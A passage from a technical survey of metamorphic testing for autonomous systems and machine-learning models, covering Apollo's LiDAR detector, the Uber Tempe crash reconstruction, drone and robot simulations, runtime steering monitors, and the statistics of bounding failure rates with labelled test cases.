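Their relation resembles the off-road relation for the rule-based detector. Let O be the set of obstacles that Apollo reports for a sweep, and O′ the set it reports for the same sweep with a few extra points scattered outside the drivable area. Every obstacle in O must also appear in O′ (O ⊆ O′). The extra points could represent airborne particles or sensor noise. For example, an insect 100 m away, off the road, should not cause Apollo to miss a pedestrian in front of the car.

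The source test cases came from a recording that Baidu's engineers made in September 2017 with a Velodyne HDL-64E sensor. For each condition, Zhou and Sun picked 1,000 sweeps at random, ran Apollo on them, added 10, 100 or 1,000 points to each and ran Apollo again. They gave each new point a random height between the lowest and highest in the sweep, and chose its brightness in a similar way. Even 1,000 points is less than 1% of the points in a normal sweep.

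| Points added outside the road | Pairs tested | Pairs in which Apollo reported fewer obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 27 (2.7%) |
| 100 | 1,000 | 121 (12.1%) |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 335 (33.5%) |

The number of detected objects fell for all four of Apollo's object types, most often for cars, then pedestrians, cyclists and unknown objects. In one sweep, Apollo no longer detected three cars on the road after the researchers added 1,000 points. In another, adding ten points was enough to make it miss a pedestrian.

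Zhou and Sun reported the problem to Baidu on 10 March 2018. Nine days later, Apollo's perception team confirmed it, writing "It might happen", and suggested retraining the network on altered copies of its training data, a technique called data augmentation.

Zhou and Sun compared only the number of obstacles in the two outputs. If the relation holds, O′ has at least as many obstacles as O, so a drop proves a violation. But if Apollo loses a pedestrian and reports a phantom car elsewhere, the total stays the same and the test passes, so the true violation rates are at least as high as the reported ones. Some drops may be harmless, though. If Apollo first reports a lorry as two obstacles and then, correctly, as one, the total falls although nothing has vanished. The counts for each type have a similar weakness, because relabelling a car as "unknown" lowers the number of cars. Matching the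 boxes one by one, as MetaOD does for photographs, would separate these cases.

Zhou and Sun also did not report a control in which Apollo processed the same sweep twice. Pham and colleagues later found that some detectors give slightly different results on identical input, and this variation alone could lower the count in some pairs. But it would affect all three conditions equally, so it can hardly account for more than the 2.7% seen with ten points. It might explain much of that figure but only a small part of the 33.5%. The most striking claim, that ten points can hide an obstacle, therefore needs the control most.

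The violation rates also rise more slowly than the number of points. If every ten points had an independent 2.7% chance of causing a violation, 100 points would cause violations in 24% of pairs and 1,000 points in 94%. One explanation is that only some sweeps contain an obstacle that Apollo barely detects. Another is that many added points create phantom obstacles, which offset the lost obstacles in the count.

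The 2.7% is the share of sweeps from one morning's recording in which the number of detected obstacles fell. Zhou and Sun describe it as the probability that ten random points make the car miss an obstacle, but a sweep lasts about a tenth of a second, and the tracker, which they did not test, might still follow an obstacle during a sweep in which the detector misses it.

### Which stage lost the obstacles

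Zhou and Sun conclude from these and earlier results that metamorphic testing can find fatal errors in vehicles that run on either conventional algorithms or deep learning. The part of Apollo they tested contains both, so whether the experiment supports the claim for each depends on which stage lost the obstacles.

If the filter works as specified and the network receives only the points on the road, the network's input is the same in both runs, and the relation holds for the same reason as in the rule-based detector. Only a fault in the filter or variation between runs could violate the relation. Two security papers, *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) and *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), describe Apollo as passing only the points on the road to the network.

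Apollo's documentation page *3D Obstacle Perception* gives the same description, but its list of settings contradicts that description. The setting "use_full_cloud", which is on by default, makes the network use every point in the sweep, including those outside the road.

With this setting on, a stray point could change which obstacles Apollo detects. Apollo divides the ground up to 60 m from the sensor in each direction into 512 by 512 cells, each about 23 cm wide, and computes eight numbers per cell. These include the greatest height, the mean height and brightness, the number of points and whether the cell is empty. One stray point in an empty cell changes six of the eight. Like CenterPoint, the network combines neighbouring cells, so the change can affect its predictions on the road. Conventional code then discards every cell that the network scores below 0.5 for being part of an object,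 and every group of cells with a confidence below 0.1 or fewer than three points. A very small change can therefore remove an obstacle that was just above one of these limits.

Two further pieces of evidence point to the network. Baidu proposed retraining, which would not repair a filter, and a detector from a later version of Apollo lost obstacles when Pham and colleagues removed one or two points. The filter can mistake a point just beside the road for one on it, because it looks up each point in a grid of 25 cm squares. But ten points scattered over a wide area would rarely land that close to the edge. The box builder is an unlikely cause because it only draws boxes around objects that it receives.

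Zhou and Sun do not report the setting they used or the output of each stage. Rerunning the violating pairs with "use_full_cloud" off would largely show where the violations came from. Any that disappeared would have come from the network's use of off-road points, and any that remained would suggest a problem in the filter or variation between runs.

The experiment is thus good evidence about a trained model inside a larger system, but it shows no fault in a conventional program. For conventional software, Zhou and Sun rely on other tests, including their group's work on Google Maps. Finding a route is a classic task for conventional algorithms. One of the group's relations was that adding a restriction, such as avoiding tolls, should not lead to a better route. The tests exposed many errors, including a 4.9-mile route between two points that were almost in the same place.

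### What the Uber car detected

Zhou and Sun open their article with a crash in Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road. The crash happened eight days after they sent their report to Baidu. They note that Apollo used the same type of LiDAR sensor, and ask whether software could misread LiDAR data so badly that it fails to detect a pedestrian. They answer yes, but only for Apollo, because they had no access to Uber's software.

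The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and its record shows that the car detected her. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before impact from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected her, and the software labelled her a vehicle |
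| 5.2 | LiDAR detected her, and the label changed to "other" |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The label switched between "vehicle" and "other"; the software predicted that she would stand still or move along the next lane |
| 2.6 | The label changed to "bicycle", and the software again predicted no movement |
| 1.5 | The label returned to "other"; she was partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around her |
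| 1.2 | The software recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The software sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown |

The system tracked the pedestrian until the car hit her at about 63 km/h, but it failed to predict her path. Whenever the system changed its label for her, a design rule discarded her earlier positions, so the software could not detect that she was crossing. The car had time to stop, since 3.9 seconds before impact it was 74 m away, travelling at 72 km/h, and needed about 42 m to stop within the system's braking limits.

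Uber had also added the one-second delay deliberately, because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, and it relied on the operator behind the wheel to step in. The NTSB named the operator's distraction by a mobile phone as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.

Zhou and Sun's relation concerns obstacles that vanish from the output, so the crash is not an example of the failure they found. A relation about predicted paths would have come closer to what went wrong. According to the NTSB, the software could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk if it kept labelling them a pedestrian. A tester could replay such a track twice, the second time with the label changed to "other" for a single moment. The positions are the same, so the predicted path should hardly change, but under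 Uber's rule it would switch from crossing the road to standing still. Uber has since changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes.

### Rotated scenes and reversed flights

Complete systems are easier to test in a simulator than on a road. In a closed-loop test, the simulated vehicle moves as its software commands, and the movement determines what its sensors measure next. Lindvall, Porter and colleagues (2017) tested drone control software this way in *Metamorphic Model-Based Testing of Autonomous Systems*. They flew the drone among obstacles in various formations, then rotated or shifted the whole scene and flew it again. The drone should behave the same relative to the scene each time.

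Rotating some scenes changed how the drone behaved. One bug was in the program that senses and avoids obstacles, which misbehaved for certain numerical values and made the drone crash. Angles can cause this kind of bug. Suppose a program finds the direction of an obstacle by averaging the bearings of its two edges. If the edges are at 179° and −179°, only 2° apart, the average is 0°, the opposite direction. If the tester rotates the scene by 90°, the edges are at −91° and −89°, and the average of −90° is correct. Testers could easily miss such a bug if they tried only one orientation, but with the rotation relation they can test many orientations without a list of correct flight paths.

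Another problem appeared only after hundreds of tests with different rotations, when the drone had trouble landing. The researchers had rotated every object in the scene except the sun, so in some orientations a shadow fell on the landing pad and interfered with the drone's vision system. The violation was technically a false alarm because the two scenes were not equivalent, but it was useful because shadows also fall on real landing pads. The researchers switched to a vision sensor that is less sensitive to changes in light.

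Adigun, Eisele and Felderer (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations*, built on this work with a conventional avoidance algorithm, the potential-field method. The algorithm treats each obstacle as a source of repulsion that grows as the drone approaches. For an obstacle at distance d, the repulsive potential is

U = ½k(1/d − 1/d₀)² if d is less than d₀, and 0 otherwise,

where k is a constant and d₀ is the distance at which avoidance begins. With k = 1 and d₀ = 10 m, U is 0.005 at a distance of 5 m and 0.405 at 1 m, which is 81 times as much. The drone measured distances with a simulated LiDAR sensor that scans in one horizontal plane.

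The researchers flew the drones between points 100 m apart in Gazebo, a common robot simulator, and describe two of their relations in detail:

- One drone flies from A to B past obstacles and then back from B to A. It must make at least one avoidance manoeuvre in each direction.
- Two drones fly separate paths without obstacles, and then fly them in reverse. They must make no avoidance manoeuvres, and for each drone the distance and duration must agree between the two directions, within 1 m and 3 s.

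The relation with obstacles is weaker than it looks, because a tester can check each flight alone for at least one manoeuvre, and comparing the flights adds nothing. The researchers first planned to require the same number of manoeuvres in both directions, but dropped this because an irregularly shaped obstacle can justify different paths. As a result, the relation held on a run in which the drone flew 190 m in one direction and 127 m in the other. Over 15 runs, the most common number of manoeuvres was about 12 on the way out and 6 on the way back.

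The stricter version would have been valid if it had required the obstacles to look the same from A as from B. The flight back should then be the flight out rotated by 180°, and a large difference would be a violation.

Adigun and colleagues nonetheless found several flaws, mainly by watching the flights and reading the logs. The avoidance distance d₀ stayed the same however slowly the drone flew. Near an obstacle, the drone repeatedly backed away to that distance and approached again, so it flew in a zigzag. When two drones headed for the same target, they sometimes kept dodging in the same direction and moved further and further from it. One such flight took over 13 minutes, while most others took one to three.

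The flat scan caused problems too. The sensor did not register the lower parts of the drone's path, and the drone twice touched a fire engine with a ladder on its roof. It also flew around walls it could easily have flown over.

In a more serious bug, a drone avoiding an obstacle would suddenly register that it had reached its waypoints and land far from any of them. A developer of the flight software suspected that the command to move away from the obstacle conflicted with the command to move towards the target. The bug did not recur after the researchers stopped the drone from pursuing waypoints while it avoided obstacles.

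The relation without obstacles failed once, when one drone took a few seconds to recognise that it had arrived and the durations differed by about 7 s. Adigun and colleagues blamed an overloaded computer, raised the tolerance from 3 s to 10 s, and then saw no further violations. Their explanation is plausible, because they timed the flights with an ordinary clock, which keeps running when the simulation slows down. But the wider tolerance would also hide a real delay of up to 10 s in recognising a waypoint, and this software had another bug in the same function. Measuring simulated time, or repeating the flight on an idle computer, would have tested the explanation better.

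### Robots that follow written instructions

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction, such as "Pick the apple", and output the movements of a robot arm. Unlike conventional control software, they have no rules that a tester can consult after a violation. In February 2026, *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* reported tests of five such models on two simulated robots and four kinds of task, such as picking up an object or putting one inside another.

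The usual oracle in this field checks the final state. For "Pick the apple", it checks whether the robot ends up holding the apple. Someone has to write this check for each task, and it ignores how the arm got there. The five metamorphic relations compare the path of the robot's hand instead:

- Replacing the verb with a synonym ("Grab the apple") should leave the path unchanged.
- Adding an object that is not in the way should leave it unchanged.
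- Slightly changing the light should leave it unchanged.
- Negating the instruction ("Don't pick the apple") should change it.
- Moving the target should change the path by an amount roughly in proportion. If the limits are half and twice the shift, a 10 cm shift should change the path by 5 to 20 cm.

The researchers measured the difference between two paths with the Fréchet distance. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, each at any speed but never backwards, this distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both reach the end. The researchers used tolerances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 m.

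They started from 1,864 runs in which the robot had succeeded and made five follow-up test cases from each, one per relation, or 9,320 in total. The goal check failed in 4,295 of the follow-up runs (46%). The table compares these failures with the violations of the relations.

| Tolerance | Pairs that violate a relation | Share of runs flagged when the goal check failed | Share of runs flagged when the goal check passed |
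|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 7,182 (77%) | 85% | 70% |
| 0.2 m | 4,510 (48%) | 59% | 40% |
| 0.3 m | 2,300 (25%) | 33% | 18% |

The violation rates provide little information about the models because the researchers set the tolerances at about the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances in a preliminary analysis. About 80%, 50% and 20% of distances would be expected to exceed them, and the observed rates are close to that. The last two columns show that the relations flagged failed runs more often than successful ones at every tolerance, so violations are somewhat informative about failure. But the relations are a poor substitute for the goal check, because they flagged many successful runs and, at the two looser tolerances, missed between two fifths and two thirds of the failures.

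The researchers regard the extra violations as a strength, because the goal check cannot detect clumsy movements. They had two experts watch paired videos of 192 cases. The cases flagged by the goal check were mostly incomplete tasks or wrong sequences of actions, while those flagged by the metamorphic relations included roundabout paths, unstable movements and collisions. The experts described why the robot had failed, so the study did not measure how many violations were harmless. A violation can be harmless if, for example, the robot takes a different but equally good path to an apple.

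Like the Apollo experiment, this one lacks a control, and here the control matters more. Suppose a robot grasps an apple in 60% of its attempts, whatever the wording. If the tester keeps only the successful attempts and repeats them with a synonym, 40% of the repeats will fail, although the synonym had no effect. The researchers used the same random seed to set up the scenes but do not report repeating runs with unchanged input. Some of the models also generate each movement by gradually refining random values, so their output may vary from run to run. Part of the 46% could therefore be ordinary unreliability.

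Adding an object caused the most violations, with the highest rate in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task at the loosest tolerance. The researchers placed the new object 10 cm from the target, which may be close enough to justify a change in the robot's approach. Moving the object further away would show how much of the effect comes from distraction and how much from caution.

### Checking relations while a vehicle drives

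Metamorphic relations can also provide warnings while a vehicle is moving. *MARMOT* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) does this for neural networks that steer by camera. For each camera image, the monitor makes a changed copy, passes it to the same network and compares the two steering commands. The vehicle follows only the command for the real image.

On the small physical rover, the most effective of the five relations mirrors the image left to right, which should reverse the sign of the steering command. If the network outputs 0.30 for the real image and −0.22 for the mirrored one, the mismatch is 0.08. The other relations darken the image, change its contrast, add noise or blur it, and the command should stay nearly the same. The monitor combines the mismatches from the last ten images so that one odd image does not trigger an alarm. On the rover, it raises the alarm when the combined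 mismatch exceeds the highest value from seven normal laps by more than 10%.

Ayerdi and colleagues tested the monitor on recordings from a driving simulator and recordings of the rover following lanes of coloured tape on two indoor circuits. The vehicle left the lane in every recording, and in several places in the simulated ones. They compared the monitor with others, including one that trains ten networks and measures how much they disagree, and one that reconstructs each camera image and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of an unfamiliar scene.

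| Cause of the failure | Mirrored image | Ten networks | Image reconstruction, best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rover: camera images altered | 35% and 65% | 31% and 37% | 17% and 27% |
| Rover: surroundings altered | 44% and 56% | 11% and 11% | 18% and 11% |
| Rover: faulty network | 100% and 100% | 53% and 33% | 12% and 9% |
| Simulator: bad weather or darkness | 54% | 26% | 100% |
| Simulator: faulty network | 43% | 22% | 79% |

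The figures are the shares of failures that each monitor flagged, given separately for the rover's two circuits. On the rover, the mirror relation did best throughout. In the simulator, image reconstruction was far better at recognising bad weather, while the contrast relation did best for faulty networks, flagging 88% of failures. No relation was best everywhere, so an engineer would have to choose one for each vehicle and check it on that vehicle.

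The 100% detection rate for faulty networks needs some caution. The researchers planted only three kinds of fault, using DeepCrime operators that changed the learning rate, added noise to the training images or replaced some recorded steering angles with random ones. The faulty networks also took about 40 and 20 seconds, on average, to leave the lane on the two circuits, compared with about 7 and 5 seconds for the altered images. Any alarm before the exit counted as a detection, so the monitor had several times as long to raise an alarm for the faulty networks. The monitor's surroundings test used only nine recordings per circuit.

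Mirroring caused three false alarms on the second circuit and none on the first. In the simulator, mirroring and the contrast relation each had a false-alarm rate of 20%. Both rates came from a recording that was also used to train the network, and they might be higher on new roads. False alarms are themselves a safety risk, as Uber's one-second delay shows.

The monitor needs only one extra run of the network per image, compared with ten for the group of networks. Like other metamorphic tests, it misses consistent errors: a network that always steers straight ahead would leave the road at the first bend without triggering an alarm. Ayerdi and colleagues note that the relation suits lane-keeping but not overtaking, which drivers usually do on one side only.

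All the monitors ran on recorded drives, so no alarm slowed a vehicle. The results show whether a warning came before the vehicle left the lane, but not whether it came early enough to prevent the departure.

### Danger on the road and faults in the simulator

Closed-loop tests can show whether an inconsistency leads to danger. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 m during one LiDAR sweep. If a pedestrian 60 m ahead vanishes from a single sweep, the car can recover in the next, but if the pedestrian stays missing for two seconds, the car covers 28 m in that time. Pham and colleagues found that Apollo often compensated for such errors by revising its plans. *On the Robustness Evaluation of 3D Obstacle Detection Against Specifications*, a later account of the same framework, stresses that the errors spread to other modules and endanger the vehicle. Both can be true, depending on the scene and how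 long the error lasts.

Closed-loop tests also catch the opposite case, in which an error looks harmless but its effect grows. A one-degree error in a car's direction, if it persists, takes the car 0.9 m sideways over 50 m. A test on separate images would not reveal this drift, because each image comes from a recording in which the car drove correctly.

*Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of the Interfuser driving system in the Carla simulator. Its tool searches for scenes, and changes to them, that make one version violate a metamorphic relation much more severely than the other. The search starts from scenes based on real driving data and penalises those that stray far from that data. It found more of these severe differences than simpler searches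 did.

They argue that metamorphic relations can reveal unsafe behaviour that a fixed safety limit misses. Suppose a car must pass pedestrians at a distance of at least 1 m. In dry weather, the old and new versions of its software both pass at 3 m. In light rain, the old version still passes at 3 m, but the new one passes at 1.2 m. Both versions stay within the limit, but the new one violates the relation that light rain should hardly change the distance. The violation is an early sign of trouble, although the car did not collide with anyone in this scene. A tester needs to know both the change in distance and the distance that remains to decide how urgent the problem is.

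The drawback of closed-loop testing is that a violation can come from the simulator or the test set-up. In the drone studies, the sun that did not rotate and the overloaded computer both caused violations, and neither was a fault in the control software. Comparing two versions in the same simulator, as Yousefizadeh and colleagues do, removes part of this problem, because a simulator error that affects both versions equally does not show up as a difference between them. However, the comparison also misses any fault that the two versions share.

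The simplest check on a single version is to run the unchanged scenario many times. If the flight times differ by 7 s between runs, a tolerance of 3 s will produce false alarms. A tester can also apply relations to the simulator alone. In the drone example, the tester could rotate the scene and read the simulated LiDAR distances without running the avoidance program. If the distances change, the simulator has a fault. *Validation of Dynamic Simulation Models using Metamorphic Testing and Given-When-Then Patterns* proposes such relations for checking simulation models that have no test oracle.

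If the simulator passes, the tester can record the sensor data from both runs and feed them to the control software again, outside the simulator. If Lindvall and colleagues' drone had received the same distances in every orientation and still steered differently, the fault would have to be in its software. This replay works for a single decision but not for a whole flight, because once the software steers differently, the recorded distances no longer match the drone's position.

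## Comparisons with labelled examples

To learn whether ordinary tests with known answers would have found the same failures as metamorphic tests, an experimenter has to run both on the same program. Counting violations is not enough. The comparison is easy to make in a laboratory with a conventional program, because a corrected copy can supply the expected answers.

### Five Java programs

Liu and colleagues ran this experiment in 2014 on five Java programs, with 4,733 mutants in all. Students without testing experience wrote the metamorphic relations. After three hours of training, each student had 90 minutes per program and worked alone. Together they produced 99 valid relations.

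Each method could use up to 1,000 test inputs per program. Random testing without an oracle detected only crashes. Random testing with an oracle compared every output with that of the correct program. Metamorphic testing took its source test cases from the same random inputs and used the rest of its allowance for follow-up test cases. For example, with 16 relations that each need one source and one follow-up input, the limit allows 58 source test cases and 928 follow-ups.

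Liu and colleagues scored the metamorphic relations by (m − c)/(o − c), where c is the number of mutants that crash in random testing, o is the number that random testing detects with the oracle, and m is the number that metamorphic testing detects. If c = 300, o = 700 and m = 660, the score is 360/400, or 0.9.

| Task of the program | Lines of code | Mutants | Score with all relations | Average number of relations needed for 0.9 |
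|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the nearest neighbours of a point | 153 | 698 | 0.96 | 5 of 16 |
| Minimise a finite automaton (a simple state machine) | 929 | 1,660 | 1.03 | 4 of 16 |
| Pack items into several knapsacks | 808 | 1,905 | 1.02 | 4 of 27 |
| Multiply sparse matrices | 259 | 212 | 1.18 | 3 of 22 |
| Cover a set with few subsets | 211 | 258 | 1.00 | 6 of 18 |

The scores above 1 arose because some follow-up test cases triggered faults that the random inputs missed. An oracle that checked those test cases would have detected the same mutants, since a relation fails only when at least one output is wrong. The score therefore combines the effect of the new inputs with the effect of checking outputs. Running the oracle on the follow-up test cases would have separated the two.

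Before planting any faults, Liu and colleagues checked the relations on the original programs, which came from published sources, and found three real faults. The matrix program set the wrong element of an array to 1, and 17 of its 22 relations exposed this. The knapsack program added up weights where it needed profits, which 11 of its 27 relations exposed, and used a wrong index elsewhere, which 19 exposed. Tests with expected answers could have caught these faults too, but for the knapsack program someone would first have had to work out the best packing another way.

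Liu and colleagues use polynomials to explain why so few relations are enough. Two different polynomials of degree n or less agree on at most n inputs. If the correct and faulty functions are both such polynomials, a few known answers at random inputs will almost certainly distinguish them. The researchers treat a relation as similar to one known answer.

Metamorphic testing can miss a fault that a single labelled example would reveal, because a faulty function can satisfy a relation on every input. Suppose a program should return x² but returns 2x². It satisfies f(−x) = f(x) and f(2x) = 4f(x) for every x, so testing these two relations would never reveal the fault. Testing f(xy) = f(x)f(y) would, since the program returns 72 for 6, but its answers for 2 and 3 multiply to 8 × 18 = 144. The labelled example 3² = 9 would also reveal the fault, because the program returns 18.

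The kind of relation therefore matters more than the number. Liu and colleagues asked four experienced testers to group each program's relations by similarity, then compared sets containing at most one relation from each group with random sets of the same size. In 14 of the 20 combinations of tester and program, the diverse sets detected significantly more mutants and their results varied less.

All five programs are short and precisely specified, and the planted faults were small coding errors. A handful of relations can't be expected to approximate an oracle as closely for a trained detector.

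### One digit classifier, upright and tilted

Many changes to an image don't change its label. For example, a 7 tilted by 10° is still a 7. If the original image has a label, the tester can check the outputs for both the original and the changed image against it. This detects every error that comparing the two outputs with each other would detect, because two different outputs cannot both match one label. It also detects errors where both outputs are wrong in the same way. When labels exist, this kind of relation is therefore useful for generating new test inputs, but comparing the outputs with each other detects no additional errors.

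In *Testing Deep Learning Models*, Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker (2022) review five techniques but experiment only with metamorphic testing and mutation testing. They tested a classifier of handwritten digits that was right on 99.26% of the ordinary test images. They then changed the test images and measured the accuracy of this classifier and of versions they had trained on images changed in the same way.

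| Change to the test images | Accuracy, trained on original images | Accuracy, trained on changed images |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, 30° | 96.23% | 99.20% |
| Rotation, 60° | 74.99% | 98.80% |
| Rotation, 90° | 57.04% | 98.45% |
| Shift, 0.1 | 93.02% | 99.16% |
| Shift, 0.25 | 40.67% | 98.24% |
| Shift, 0.5 | 17.00% | 86.82% |
| Shear, 25° | 98.10% | 99.13% |
| Shear, 85° | 62.48% | 97.27% |
| Zoom, 0.5 to 1.5 | 90.24% | 98.81% |
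| Zoom, 2.5 to 3.5 | 23.56% | 97.18% |

The ordinary test set did not expose these weaknesses. Its digits are centred, like those in the training set, so a score of 99.26% does not measure accuracy on digits near the edge. Training on changed images removed most of the weakness and usually lowered accuracy on the original images by about one percentage point or less. But a network trained only on images with the strongest zoom classified just 17.21% of ordinary digits correctly. A tester who ran only the changed images would have seen 97.18% accuracy and missed this failure.

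The 90° rotation is a doubtful test because a 9 looks roughly like an upside-down 6. A 6 turned 90° clockwise looks like a 9 turned 90° anticlockwise, and no classifier can label both correctly from the image alone. Ahuja and colleagues give the setting only as 90. If they turned every digit the same way, a network could learn to tell the two shapes apart. If they turned each digit by a random angle of up to 90° in either direction, as image tools commonly do, the shapes would coincide only when the digits were turned the full 90° in opposite directions.

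The retrained network scored 98.45%, so the rotated images still held enough information to tell the digits apart. A scanner that receives forms in any orientation needs to read sideways digits, but for one that reads only upright forms, most of the errors behind the 57.04% do not matter. With the largest shift, even retraining reached only 86.82%, probably because parts of some digits had moved out of the image and the labels no longer described what was left.

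For a classifier this accurate, the relation would have given nearly the same result without labels. At 30°, the classifier got 0.74% of the original images and 3.77% of the rotated ones wrong. The share of pairs with different answers must therefore lie between 3.03% (the difference) and 4.51% (the sum). The relation misses errors only when both answers are wrong in the same way, which can happen in at most 0.74% of pairs.

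### Several changes at once

A real image can be dark, blurred and tilted at the same time. Testing every combination of such changes takes a lot of computation. *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) presents a tool that runs some of the tests and predicts the results of the rest. The tool scores a model by the share of labelled inputs that the model still classifies correctly after a given combination of changes.

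Each of the three kinds of change has six levels of severity, counting "none", which gives 6³ = 216 combinations. One leaves the input unchanged, 15 apply one change, 75 apply two and 125 apply three. The tool runs the 91 combinations with at most two changes and trains a random forest, a standard prediction method built from many decision trees, to predict the results of the other 125.

If the changes acted independently, a model's score under all of them would be the product of its scores under each. A model that scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 under three separate changes would score 0.504 under all three. The digit results of Ahuja and colleagues allow a rough check. A 30° rotation and a 0.1 shift should together give 0.9623 × 0.9302, or 89.5%, and the measured accuracy was 87.3%. For 60° and 0.2, the product is 42.1% and the measurement 39.1%. Their table lists these measurements as results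 for changed training images and original test images. This is almost certainly a mistake, since the row for original training images would then show 99.3% under changes that separately lower accuracy by 3 and 6 points. Both combinations lowered accuracy slightly more than independence predicts, which is why the tool learns from pairs of changes instead of multiplying.

Arif and colleagues tried the tool on four image tasks, including traffic signs and objects in street scenes, and one text task. They report an aggregate error below 7% and 58% to 83% fewer model runs than a full test. The predictions were least certain when all three changes had a severity of at least 3, which is where a tester would most want them. The tool had run no tests in that region, and the largest error there for any of the five tasks was 0.109. The tool can still find weak spots with an error of this size, but the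 error is far too large to support a claim about rare failures.

Combining changes also makes it harder to tell whether an image is still valid. Arif and colleagues scored realism by comparing the changed images with the originals, where a higher score means less realistic. They found two street images with equal scores, one recognisable and the other not. A user can set a limit on the score, but someone has to look at the images to choose that limit.

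### Where labels and relations disagree

The largest direct comparison uses text, but the same logic applies to images. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* reports results for 561,267 groups of related inputs run on three language models, with labels for the source inputs. Each group was checked for whether the source answer matched its label and whether the relation held. Both checks passed in about 53% of the groups and failed in about 10%. Only the label check failed in 27%, and only the relation check failed in 11%. The proportions depend strongly on the task.

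| Task | Both checks passed | Only the label check failed | Only the relation failed | Both failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 59% | 23% | 13% | 6% |
| Answer questions | 67% | 21% | 9% | 3% |
| Name the relation between two things | 9% | 57% | 4% | 30% |
| Rate the sentiment of a text | 59% | 13% | 22% | 5% |

The second column shows the errors that the relations miss because the model repeats its wrong answer. Overall, about 37% of the source answers were wrong according to the labels, and the relations detected little more than a quarter of these. But a label can also be wrong or too narrow. For "David Bowie" and "Space Oddity", both "singer" and "author" are correct, while the label allows only one answer, so some of the 57% in the third row are correct answers that the labels mark as wrong.

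In most of the 11% of cases, the model answered the original correctly and the changed version wrongly. Metamorphic testing finds these failures, which a test with only the original examples would miss because it never runs the changed versions. The researchers checked manually and found that some of the failures were false alarms.

*Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (Duran, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) compared metamorphic testing with testing against labelled examples on MediaPipe Holistic, a trained model that locates shoulders, elbows and other landmarks on people. The comparison used 835 film frames with hand-labelled landmarks. Each method flagged frames that the other passed, and metamorphic testing flagged more overall unless the tolerance was very strict.

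Duran and colleagues counted failures in a way that favours metamorphic testing. Each frame had one comparison with its labels but about 120 changed versions, and a single violation made the frame a failure. If each version had an independent 1.5% chance of a violation, 84% of the frames would fail. About 83% failed with the loosest tolerance, which counts only cases where the model found a person in one version and nobody in the other. Some changes were severe, such as cutting the resolution to a tenth, but they also report results for a smaller set that excludes such extremes.

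Every film frame contains a person. When the model detected nobody in either the original or the changed version, the metamorphic relation held and the test missed the failure. Testing more changed versions of the same frame would reveal the failure only if the model detected the person in at least one of them.

### How many labelled cases a failure rate needs

Labelled examples can also support a claim that relations can't, namely an upper limit on how often a system fails. Suppose each case fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

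(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 2.996/p.

The limit is therefore about 3/n. To show that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, a tester needs about 30,000 independent labelled cases with no failures. If one case fails, the factor rises from 3 to about 4.74, and the tester needs about 47,400 cases with no further failure. The 3,769 sweeps that Pham and colleagues used for LiDAR tests could at best support a limit of about 1 in 1,260.

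Safety-critical systems do have targets of this size. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, list 1 failure in 10,000 uses as the limit for rarely used parts at the strictest level of an international safety standard. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) sets a similar target for aircraft software, which may miss a certain runway sign in fewer than 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. How often a system fails also depends on what the rate counts. A LiDAR detector that fails on 1 sweep in 10,000, at ten sweeps a second, fails about every 17 minutes.

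A large enough test can allow some failures. In an example from *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022), a stop-sign detector passes if it misses fewer than 149 of 100,000 images with stop signs. The calculation assumes perfect labels and a representative sample of German streets.

Goldman and Tsotsos doubt that such samples exist for most vision tasks. People collect images from convenient places and fill quotas for each class, so the 3/n rule does not apply to the resulting collection, however large it is. An exception might be all the X-rays one hospital takes in a year, used as a sample of its future X-rays.

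*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes a partial remedy, which is to weight the test results by how often each condition occurs in use. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians by day and 2% at night, and half the test images show night scenes. Its miss rate on the test set is 1.05%. If a tenth of the driving happens at night, the weighted rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2%, or 0.29%. Weighting cannot correct for conditions that are missing from the test images or that nobody thought to list.

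### Ten variants of one image

A tester with 3,000 labelled images might make ten variants of each and claim 30,000 cases. The variants of an image are not independent, because they show the same pedestrian, clothes and street.

Suppose 1 scene in 1,000 contains a pedestrian whom the detector misses in every variant, and the detector makes no other errors. Its true failure rate is then ten times the limit the tester wants to show. The chance that none of the 3,000 scenes contains such a pedestrian is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, and all 30,000 variants would then pass. With 30,000 independent scenes, the chance of no failures would be about one in ten trillion. The variants therefore support a limit of 1 in 1,000, the same as the 3,000 original images.

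Usually some variants of a difficult image fail and others pass, so extra variants add a little information. A standard approximation from survey statistics treats k images with m variants each as km/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent cases, where ρ is the correlation between the results for two variants of the same image. With ρ = 0.5, the 30,000 variants of 3,000 images are equivalent to about 5,450 independent cases. A hundred variants per image would raise this only to about 5,940, and more variants could never raise it above 3,000/0.5 = 6,000.

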